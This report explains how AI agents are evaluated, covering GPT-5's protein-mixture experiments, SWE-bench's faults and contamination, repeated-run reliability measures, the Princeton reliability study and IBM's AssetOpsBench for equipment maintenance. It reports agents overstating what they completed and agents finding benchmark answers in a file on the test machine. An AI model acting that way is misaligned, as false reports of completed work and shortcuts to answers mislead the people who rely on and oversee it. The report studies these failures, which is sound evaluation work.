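| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any data |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Extra ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | New DNA and better cell extract; internet access, more detailed data and the paper with the previous record |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Nothing major |
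| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A different way of scoring designs |

Smith and colleagues report 29,527 different mixtures over six months, although the figures for the six steps add up to 28,008. R&D World reported 36,000 experiments. This number may include mixtures that appeared on more than one plate, since 480 plates have room for 37,440.

The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. A cheaper mixture and a higher yield contributed about equally to the drop. The earlier mixture cost $1,676 a litre and yielded about 2.4 grams of protein per litre. The new one yielded 3.04 grams per litre, 27% more, and cost about $1,283 a litre, 23% less, as calculated from its yield and cost per gram.

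This result comes from 2-millilitre tubes that people filled by hand, with four copies of each mixture. In the small wells, the winning mixture yielded 0.29 grams a litre, barely more than the old one's roughly 0.25. Another of GPT-5's mixtures cost slightly more, at $430 a gram, but yielded 0.72 grams a litre in the wells. Smith and colleagues took the old record's figures from the earlier paper, so differences between the two laboratories could explain part of the gap. A 40% saving is large enough that the improvement is probably real, but its exact size is less certain.

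Ginkgo's staff also made changes to the experiment. In the early plates, the standard deviation across copies of the same mixture was often more than 40% of the mean. Staff diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others so that the robots could dispense them accurately, which brought the typical variation down to 17%. They also bought the new ingredients, switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. Cost and yield both improved sharply in step 3, which introduced the new DNA and extract at the same time as GPT-5's access to the internet and the earlier paper. The experiment can show that a mixture is cheap, but not how much GPT-5 contributed to it. There is some evidence that the model helped, since it suggested several of the ingredients on which the previous record depended before it had seen the earlier paper.

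Models may propose ideas faster than laboratories can test them, since few laboratories can test tens of thousands in six months. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, ranks how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that scientific agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

### Coding: hidden tests

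Of the three fields, coding has the most convenient check, because one program can run another and test whether it works. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses this kind of check. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of code changes). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The grader runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't been shown. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass after the patch, which helps detect whether the patch has broken something else. The patch succeeds only if it passes every test.

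OpenAI created the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. It abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, after engineers re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function named get_annotation, which the problem report never mentions, so a working patch that uses any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the original programmers had fixed together, but the task describes only one.

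OpenAI also found benchmark contamination, meaning that some of the test's tasks or solutions had ended up in the models' training data. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the official fix for one task from its identification number alone. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. While working on a third task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a certain parameter had probably been introduced in a later release of the software. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the task description did not mention it.

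These findings make the highest scores look odd. About 82 tasks are faulty (59.4% of 138), and OpenAI considered them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. Yet R&D World lists a score of 95.5% for Mythos 5, which means it failed only about 22 of the 500 tasks. Unless Anthropic had repaired the tests, the model must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty tasks. It may have worked out some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but it likely remembered many of them. Comparisons between weaker models, including the 48-point spread between K-EXAONE and its rivals, are also less reliable because some of those models may have seen more of the tasks than others.

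Tests can also accept patches that they should reject. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 AI patches without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, because they had poor style, broke other code or did not fix the original problem.

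Maintainers are also a noisy check, as they accepted only 68% of a set of human patches that the projects had merged years before. METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on ability, because the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback as a human contributor would. But the gap does suggest that readers who take test scores at face value will overestimate how much finished work an agent delivers.

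### After SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI tried to prevent leaks by using private code and public code whose licences discourage AI developers from training on it (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

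No single benchmark has taken over. Developers now report several, and the scores differ a lot:

| Benchmark | What a solution must do | Scores in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE | Solve new tasks that have no earlier public solution | GPT-5.6 Sol 72%, GPT-6 Astra 68% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Meet a detailed specification | GPT-6 Astra 56%, GPT-5.6 Sol 37% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Satisfy criteria from the project's maintainers | Claude Opus 5.5 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% |
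| Alibaba's editing benchmark | Meet every hidden requirement of a user's request | GPT-6 Astra 26.4%, Claude Opus 5 18.3% |

The top two rows use independent September results from Artificial Analysis (2026). The tasks differ in difficulty as well as grading, so the table does not isolate the effect of grading. Still, the grading in the two lowest rows is the most like a demanding colleague's review.

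Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to measure what SWE-bench missed. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers spend more than 40 hours on each task. Their criteria include requirements that the request doesn't state. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in a neighbouring part of the code, the agent should fix it in both places. A patch that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

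The Alibaba researchers started from real sessions in which users had struggled with coding agents, and wrote 2,331 hidden requirements for 273 tasks. According to Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the requirements on average but completed only 26.4% of the tasks. Each task had about 8.5 requirements, so if failures were independent, Astra would have completed only about 5% of tasks (0.699^8.5 ≈ 0.05). Its failures must therefore cluster in certain tasks, which helps a user who can predict which ones. Astra completed 17.9% of tasks that required changes across a whole project, compared with 41% of those that required only local changes.

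Some companies have stopped relying on public tests. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a private benchmark that the data company built from 65 changes its engineers had already reviewed and merged. The best agent solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts. Changes involving both Java and C++ code passed in 55% of attempts, compared with 80% for Java alone, a difference that a public benchmark of Python projects could not have measured.

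### What carries over to a plant

A plant could apply Snowflake's method to old incidents instead of old code. Engineers would give an agent the alarms and readings from the day when pump A stopped, hide what happened next, and compare its diagnosis with the operators' log. The log would serve as the answer key, but it may be wrong, as some answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* were, so someone would have to investigate each disagreement before counting it as the agent's error. If the operators started pump B and the agent would have reduced the feed, no audit of the log could show how reducing the feed would have turned out.

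Lean can help with the parts of a plant that can be described mathematically. An engineer could use it to prove that a control program never sends a start command to pump B while the pump's maintenance flag is on. The proof would cover every possible sequence of inputs, not just the ones somebody thought to test. But it wouldn't cover whether the flag is set correctly, so the program may still start the pump if a technician has taken it apart and forgotten to set the flag.

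Hidden tests carry over better, provided there is a simulator to run them in. One group of tests would check whether cooling water is flowing again, and the other whether every temperature and pressure elsewhere has stayed within its limits. The judgements of METR's maintainers suggest that an action could pass both groups and still be one that an experienced operator would refuse, perhaps because it wears out the spare pump. The simulator's developers also have to think of a fault before anyone can test for it.

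Direct experiments are the hardest of these checks to transfer to industrial plants. A bad mixture at Ginkgo wasted 20 microlitres of liquid, while a bad action on a full-size reactor could ruin a batch or injure someone. Engineers can try small changes within safe limits, or use pilot equipment, but they can rarely run four copies and a control. Ginkgo's staff knew that something was wrong with the measurements because early copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, which a single copy could not have shown.

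## Whether an agent succeeds every time: repeated-run tests

Agent tests need to repeat each task for the same reason that Ginkgo's plates needed repeated copies. A benchmark that runs each task once gives an average success rate. An operator can't tell from that average whether an agent that handled a pump alarm correctly this morning will handle the same alarm correctly tonight.

The usual measure of repeatability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Suppose that two agents both have a pass@1 of 72%, roughly what EXAONE Deep scored with single answers on AIME 2024:

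| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success | 72% on every task | 100% on 72% of tasks, 0% on the rest |
| pass@1 | 72% | 72% |
| pass^8 | 0.72^8 ≈ 7% | 72% |
| At least one success in 8 attempts | almost 100% | 72% |

The steady agent is usually easier to deploy if its failures have something recognisable in common, because a plant can then send those kinds of alarms to an operator, whereas someone has to check all of the erratic agent's work.

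The erratic agent is better only when something can check whether an answer is correct. In three attempts, it then gets at least one right answer about 98% of the time (1 − 0.28³), while the steady agent gains nothing from trying again. Automated tests can provide this check for code, but a plant rarely has an equivalent.

### τ-bench and later repeated-run tests

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for tests of customer-service agents. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. A program judges each attempt by comparing the company's records at the end with the correct ones. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25%, according to *Beyond pass@1* (2026). An agent with a 61% chance on every task would have had a pass^8 of about 2%, while one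 that always succeeded at 61% of the tasks and always failed at the rest would have had 61%, so GPT-4o was between the two.

The successor, τ²-bench, has 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools and change things, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). A control-room agent would face a similar situation, because operators and technicians keep acting on the plant while the agent works.

Estimating pass^k takes some care. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the standard estimate is

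pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one of them contains nothing but successes, so pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row are served well, which is too pessimistic. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The formula is right on average over many tasks, but it jumps around for a single task when n is barely larger than k. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%.

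Some newer tests use many more runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports on 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times:

| Model | At least one success in 20 | pass^20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

These models can do most of the tasks, but they can't do many of them reliably. The right-hand column slightly overstates how often they succeed in all 20 runs, because it raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs therefore counts as 0.36 rather than zero. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

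The best models did much better. Claude Opus 5 had a pass^20 of 47.5%, and GPT-6 Astra had 46.9%, although Astra ranked fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%. If Astra had a 58.3% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%. Its results are much more like those of the steady agent, which succeeds at the same tasks each time. A buyer who compared only single-attempt scores would have chosen a less dependable model.

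An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes repeating benchmark tasks five times. Some results got better and others got worse, so the average barely moved, but of 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. Most tasks hardly varied, and the noise came from a minority that repeated runs can identify. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated runs to sort tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves.

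Consistent results aren't necessarily good. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), where agents reconstruct electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max had similar scores across two runs only because they scored near zero in both. Claude Opus 5.5 passed a third of the 18 tasks in both runs.

### The Princeton study

pass^k measures one kind of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton wanted to cover the others too, and Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They defined twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1.

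**Consistency** is whether the agent behaves the same way each time. For a task with an observed success rate p,

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

With five runs, this measure is 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Two other measures compare the agent's actions across runs, one by how often it uses each type of action and the other by the order of the actions. A fourth measures variation in cost, time and similar resources. For example, if the standard deviation is half the mean, it is e^(−0.5), or 0.61.

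**Robustness** is whether the agent still works when conditions change. The researchers made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, renamed data fields and reworded instructions. Each score is the accuracy under the change divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. A fall from 80% to 72% scores 0.9.

**Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. After a task, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with the outcomes.

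**Safety** combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breach is. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation in each remaining task, where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Overall,

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The total reliability score averages the first three dimensions and leaves safety out, so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster.

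The researchers used two benchmarks and ran each task five times. The first, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that require web browsing, files and code. The second was τ-bench, from which they used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. They switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words where they could, so agents in ordinary use may vary more.

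Agents handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Order often matters in a plant, where an operator opens the valve that feeds a pump before starting the pump. Reasoning models were more reliable on average than other models, but they weren't significantly more consistent on τ-bench or more predictable on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to attempt a task.

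### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The study's main claim is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on general tasks and one-seventh as fast in customer service. These ratios are out of date, and Kahn seems to have swapped the two benchmarks, since Rabanser and colleagues found slower progress on general tasks than in customer service.

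They also come from a preprint whose consistency formula wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five runs counted the same as three. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction and reports that agents had been able to find GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine and on websites that hosted copies. The researchers blocked access to these sources and added newer models. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable than their predecessors.

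On τ-bench there was clear progress. The tracker's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give these scores for models released about four months apart:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Total reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
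| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Safety | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points and reliability by only 8, but reliability started closer to its maximum. GPT-5.5 closed about 48% of the gap to a perfect score in accuracy and 40% in reliability, so by this measure reliability lagged only slightly. For outcome consistency, it closed only about 17% of the gap. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore seems well supported for consistency and for GAIA, and weaker for total reliability on τ-bench.

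GPT-5.5 had a safety score of 0.96 but broke at least one rule in about 6% of tasks. The 6% figure would be more useful for judging an agent with authority to start pumps.

Accuracy and reliability tend to go together. The six most reliable agents on the tracker are also the six most accurate. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found, in a small sample, that more accurate agents were more consistent. But the tracker's least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than most of the others, because it fails so regularly.

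An outside review on the platform PREreview praised the study but questioned the equal weights in its total score, since a bank and a research assistant would care about different failures. It also objected to using a language model to judge how harmful an agent's mistakes were, because the model's own reliability is uncertain. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids the weighting problem by keeping the measures separate and setting a minimum for each before testing begins. This would suit a plant better than a single total, because handling renamed data fields well doesn't make up for breaking a safety rule.

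Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, consider the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. They think high-stakes autonomous work would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for that to be true, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. They concede that extending their results in a straight line gives perfect reliability in about three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last.

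### When an agent should hand over to a person

An agent that sometimes fails can still be useful if it recognises the cases it is likely to get wrong. This depends partly on calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. An agent that states 90% confidence on each of 100 alarms is well calibrated on those alarms if it gets 90 right, but overconfident by 20 percentage points if it gets 70 right. Rabanser and colleagues score calibration by grouping answers by confidence, averaging the gaps across the groups and subtracting the average from 1.

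Calibration matters because any rule for handing over needs a threshold. Suppose that asking an operator costs H and a wrong action costs L. With confidence c, the agent should act alone only if

(1 − c) × L < H

If asking an operator a question takes $50 of their time and a mistake costs $5,000, the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99% confident. This rule works only if the agent's stated confidence is accurate. If the agent is right only 90% of the time when its stated confidence is above 99%, each action it takes alone has an expected loss of $500, ten times the cost of asking.

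Besides being calibrated, an agent needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that is right on 80% of alarms and states 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet an operator can't tell which alarms to check. To measure discrimination, the Princeton researchers compared every success with every failure and counted how often the success had the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.57 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72, which is better but still means that many failures can't be told from successes by their confidence. On GAIA, newer models had become better calibrated without becoming noticeably better at discrimination.

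The researchers asked the agent how confident it was after it had finished. That is too late for an irreversible action, so a plant would have to test the confidence the agent states before it sends the command. The plant could also use the agent's measured success rate on each type of alarm instead of its stated confidence. This works well for familiar faults, but a new type of fault has no record, so the agent should probably ask before acting by default.

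Developers also have a reason to discourage agents from asking for help. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that common product measures, such as completion rate and number of turns, make an agent look worse whenever it asks, even if it was right to do so. A plant that chooses an agent by its completion rate may therefore get one that rarely hands work over to a person.

### How many clean trials are enough

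Suppose an agent has handled every test alarm correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p for small p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
| --- | --- |
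| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

The last two rows correspond to the 99.9% and 99.999% that the Princeton researchers mention. If one trial fails, the number of trials required rises to about 4.7/p, or roughly 470 for a failure rate below 1%.

By this standard, most agent tests show very little about how reliably an agent performs any one task. Twenty successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate as high as almost 14%, and five out of five with a rate as high as 45%. A single-run study such as OperAItor can record at most one success for each case, which rules out only failure rates above 95%.

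The trials must also be independent and resemble the work the agent will do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison on 370 tasks whose first margin of error was too narrow because it treated the tasks as independent, although they came from only 46 code repositories. Similarly, 300 runs of the pump A alarm without a failure are evidence of a low failure rate for that alarm, but provide little evidence about a stuck valve. A new version of the model may behave differently, so the count should start again after an update.

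### Why a second agent may not help

Engineers often deal with unreliable parts by installing two. If two agents each miss 10% of faults independently, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. But suppose that 3 of those 10 percentage points come from a common-cause failure, which affects both agents, such as a failed flow sensor. Both agents then miss about 3.5% of faults, and adding more agents cannot bring this below 3%.

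Language-model agents can fail together for many reasons. Rabanser and colleagues note that they often share training data and make related mistakes, whereas the classical case for combining several opinions assumes independent errors. Two copies of one model also share every blind spot, and majority voting has the same weakness. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analysis, provides some evidence that such failures can be persistent and widespread. The same failures recurred when agents repeated tasks, and in the "divert" category, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, while the best scored 0.111.

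A validator, which accepts or rejects each action before the plant carries it out, can help more than another agent. Suppose the validator misses fewer than 1 in 100 wrong actions, and the agent proposes a wrong action on fewer than 1 in 100 alarms. If the misses are independent of the agent's errors, a wrong action gets through on fewer than 1 in 10,000 alarms. Engineers could support this figure with about 300 error-free trials of each part instead of 30,000 of the two together, though with somewhat lower confidence. But if the validator reads the same broken flow sensor as the agent, it may approve the actions it should stop. It needs separate evidence, such as the current drawn by the pump's motor.

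## AssetOpsBench: agents for equipment maintenance

AssetOpsBench, a benchmark from IBM, uses records from real cooling equipment, while most repeated-run tests use customer service, web research or office work. It covers the work of a maintenance engineer, who usually has hours or days to decide, whereas an operator facing an alarm may have minutes.

Suppose a data centre's energy use has gone up, and a manager asks whether one of its chillers (the machines that supply cold water for cooling) is wearing out. An engineer fetches the chiller's sensor history and looks up its known failure modes, the ways it can break down. Worn bearings, for example, increase vibration and lower oil pressure. A forecast may show how soon a reading will cross its limit. The engineer then checks past repairs and drafts a work order, which tells a technician what to do to which machine, and when.

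### Data, scenarios and specialist agents

For *AssetOpsBench*, Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.3 million sensor readings from four chillers and two air-handling units, 53 descriptions of failure modes and about 4,200 work orders covering 11 years. Only one of the 135 public industrial datasets they examined included work orders or similar context. They kept the gaps and flat stretches in the sensor data because engineers have to deal with those too. Agents can query the data in a simulated environment but can't affect a machine.

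The benchmark has 141 scenarios, which IBM developed with reliability engineers over 18 months. Of these, 99 need one specialist agent and 42 need several. Each specialist is a language model with its own tools:

| Specialist | Its job | A typical request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IoT | Find equipment and fetch sensor data | Download a week of cooling-load data for Chiller 6 |
| FMSR | Match failure modes to sensors | List the failures that Chiller 6's supply temperature can reveal |
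| TSFM | Forecast readings and detect anomalies | Predict Chiller 9's energy use next week |
| WO | Analyse and plan work orders | Find repairs on Chiller 9 that one visit could cover |

Some scenarios are much easier than these. One only asks whether the system supports any forecasting models.

### Chiller 9, from question to work order

Scenario 507 is a request to predict Chiller 9's energy consumption for the week of 27 April 2020. A supervising agent has the IoT specialist find the chiller's electrical power sensor and fetch its history. The readings are zero from 20 to 25 April. The correct response is to explain that the chiller was off and that there is too little data for a forecast. An agent that calls the forecasting tool anyway may produce a prediction that looks tidy but is worthless.

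The expected answer takes the zeros at face value. A dead power meter would produce the same readings, so a careful engineer would also look at the chiller's run-status signal or its water flow. (A sensor that drifts slowly would be harder to catch.)

Scenario 424 involves finding which of the same machine's corrective work orders from 2017 to 2019 could be bundled, where a bundle is at least two jobs within two weeks. The WO specialist has to match "Chiller 9" to the equipment number CWC04009, leave out preventive work, sort the remaining jobs by date and group them. If repairs fell on 3 March, 10 March and 2 May, the first two would form a bundle. Unlike the other specialists, this one writes and runs its own code. Although the logic is simple, scenario 424 was among the hardest in IBM's public competition.

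### Calling specialists as needed, or planning first

IBM compared two ways of coordinating the specialists. In the first, a supervisor calls them as tools. It sends one request, reads the answer and then decides what to ask next.

In the second, a planner writes all the steps before any specialist starts. If the question is which sensor best detects an overheating compressor in Chiller 6, step 1 lists the chiller's sensors and step 2 picks those that can detect the fault. A reviewer checks the plan, other software runs the steps in order, and a final component summarises the results.

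| | Specialists as tools | Plan first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, tasks completed | 65% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, tasks completed | 59% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1, steps per multi-agent task | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1, time per multi-agent task | 218 s | 180 s |
| Llama 4 Maverick, time per multi-agent task | 137 s | 377 s |

GPT-4.1 had the best score with the first design, and the best score among the seven models with the second was 46%. The second design probably does worse because its planner has to choose the steps before it has the data. In scenario 507 it would probably include a forecasting step, since nothing in the question suggests that the chiller was off.

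Specialisation also helped. When Patel and colleagues gave a single Llama 4 Maverick agent all the tools, it completed only 27% of the scenarios. Worked examples in the instructions mattered even more. Without them, GPT-4.1's average score on 65 of the simpler tasks fell from 80% to 33%. Running the whole benchmark with the first design cost about $300 for GPT-4.1 (roughly $2.10 per scenario) and about $130 for Llama 4 Maverick (roughly $0.90 per scenario).

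The averages don't show how poorly some models handled work orders. The small model Granite 3.3 8B solved 15 of 20 sensor-data tasks, 18 of 22 failure-mode tasks and 19 of 23 forecasting tasks, but only 2 of 36 work-order tasks. Llama 3.3 70B solved 7 of those 36. A plant could reasonably use a small model to fetch data but not to handle work orders.

These scores come from older models such as GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and the agents of late 2026 would probably do much better. The benchmark has also grown. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) reports 467 scenarios and found that failures cluster in counting across documents and linking records from different sources. *Synthetic Scenario Generation for Evaluation of Industry 4.0 Agents* (2026) adds scenarios about electrical transformers, generated from technical standards.

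*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) brings together fourteen studies that build on AssetOpsBench, several of them student projects. In one, researchers tested the effect of long reasoning by switching it on and off in a planner based on Gemma 4 26B and running 40 scenarios. Reasoning raised the clarity score from 61% to 92% and cut the rate of invented content from 12% to 5%, but added about 21% to the running time. It didn't improve data retrieval or the order in which the planner called the specialists. LG similarly found that reasoning didn't improve EXAONE 4.0's ability to call the right function.

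### Checking the grader

A program can rarely grade a maintenance answer by matching it to a number, so IBM uses a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, instead. The model receives the question, the agent's steps, the final answer and an expert's description of a good answer. It then assesses whether the agent completed the task and used the right data, and whether the result matches the expected one.

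Four experts marked a sample of 40 tasks for comparison. Two graders who both pass most answers will often agree by luck, so the researchers also used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of cases in which the graders agree and c is the share expected by chance. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts in 69% of cases, but its kappa was only 0.44, which implies about 45% agreement by chance. Llama 4 Maverick did better, so IBM chose it. Patel and colleagues report kappas of 0.62 for task completion, 0.79 for data and 0.71 for results, but do not make clear whether these measure agreement between the grader and the experts or among the experts.

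An imperfect grader can still estimate an agent's overall success rate fairly well. Suppose an agent completes 60% of its tasks, and the grader correctly identifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures. The measured score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, close to the true rate. But about 7% of the tasks marked as passes (0.04 / 0.58) are failures. That error rate may be acceptable for comparing models, but a pass from this grader is a poor basis for approving an individual work order without a separate validator.

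Another reason for caution is that Llama 4 Maverick graded its own runs as well as those of other models. Its five gradings of each run agreed about 97% of the time, so it was consistent, but not necessarily right. Some expected answers also look as if they came from one particular run. The description for scenario 511, another forecast for Chiller 9, includes recovering from initial errors, which an agent that made no errors could not do.

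The researchers repeated the grading but did not report repeated attempts at the tasks. They present pass^k as the right standard for industry but give results only for k = 1.

### How the agents failed

Patel and colleagues examined 881 recorded runs. They first sorted the errors using an existing list of 14 failure types, then had a language model propose up to two new types for each run. The second step turned up 160 cases of poor recovery from errors, 122 of agents overstating what they had completed and 110 of confusing output.

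Overstated completion is probably the most dangerous of these in maintenance. If an agent reports that it checked the vibration history when the query had failed, the planner reading the report has no reason to run the query again. Requiring the agent to attach the retrieved data would make the failed query easier to spot.

Tool errors were concentrated in a few places, including the file reader and the anomaly detector, and often involved invalid or invented inputs. Agents that wrote their own code also crashed more often than agents that called ready-made functions, which may partly explain the poor results on work orders.

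The agents failed to ask for clarification in about 10% of cases. IBM then let the specialists ask the supervisor questions, and Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate rose from 59% to 66%. The researchers note that this surpasses GPT-4.1, but they reran only Llama with the change, and its one-point lead amounts to one or two scenarios. Llama's seven-point gain is more interesting because it amounts to about ten scenarios, although with 141 scenarios in total, the margin of error on a single score is about eight points either way.

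The follow-up studies found mistakes more specific to industry. In one, 35.5% of runs contained unnecessary calls to an expensive forecasting tool. In another, a cache saved time by reusing answers to similar questions, but only 75% of its matches were correct, partly because nearly identical questions can concern different machines, such as Chiller 6 and Chiller 9.

### The public competition

IBM also ran a competition, and the AssetOpsBench paper cites over 500 submitted agents as evidence of wide adoption. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports that the platform received 507 submissions, including some after the deadline. The organisers' log for the competition itself has 300 attempts, of which 234 finished. Of the 149 registered teams, only 11 produced valid entries in both parts and received a final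 rank. Most of the "agents" were therefore repeated attempts by a fairly small number of teams.

Every team used the same model, Llama 3 70B. Teams could change how the system planned in one part of the competition, and how it carried out a fixed plan in the other. They developed their entries on 11 scenarios whose wording they never saw. The platform returned scores and groups of failure types instead of full records (*AssetOpsBench-Live*, 2026). The organisers then tested each team's best entries on 11 new scenarios.

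In the planning part, the average score fell from 54.0% to 42.7% on the new scenarios, but the teams' ranking stayed partly the same (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order). In the execution part, the average barely changed, but the first ranking did not predict the second (a correlation of −0.13). The early leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

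The retrospective describes the new scenarios as coming from unseen types of equipment, but its list shows mostly the same chillers with altered requests. One pair differs only in asking for the events of the first week of June 2020 instead of the whole month. Luck could explain much of the reshuffling, so it doesn't show that the agents couldn't cope with small changes. The leader fell from 8 correct scenarios to 5, and a score of 8 out of 11 has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. With only 13 teams, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.64 to +0.45.

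The final ranking was also fragile. The organisers added a text-similarity score on a scale of 0 to 1 to scores on a scale of 0 to 100, so text similarity counted for almost nothing instead of the intended 10%. Correcting this error would have swapped first and second place. In planning, an entry 98% similar to the starter template tied for the top public score.

The successful execution entries mostly added safeguards that caught bad intermediate answers, cleaned up the output or tried a second agent when the first one failed. One of the two teams that rose to 63.6% had such a fallback agent. The three hardest scenarios in both rounds involved work orders. The most common failure label was for giving no final answer, which is easier to notice than a false claim of success.

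### FailureSensorIQ and PHMForge

FailureSensorIQ tests the knowledge behind a diagnosis without any tools. It has 2,667 multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, such as which sensor would detect a given fault in a given machine. *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) explains that a harder version changes the option letters and rephrases the questions but leaves the required knowledge the same. *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) gives these scores:

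| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 60.4% | 49.8% |
| o3-mini | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.0% | 29.4% |
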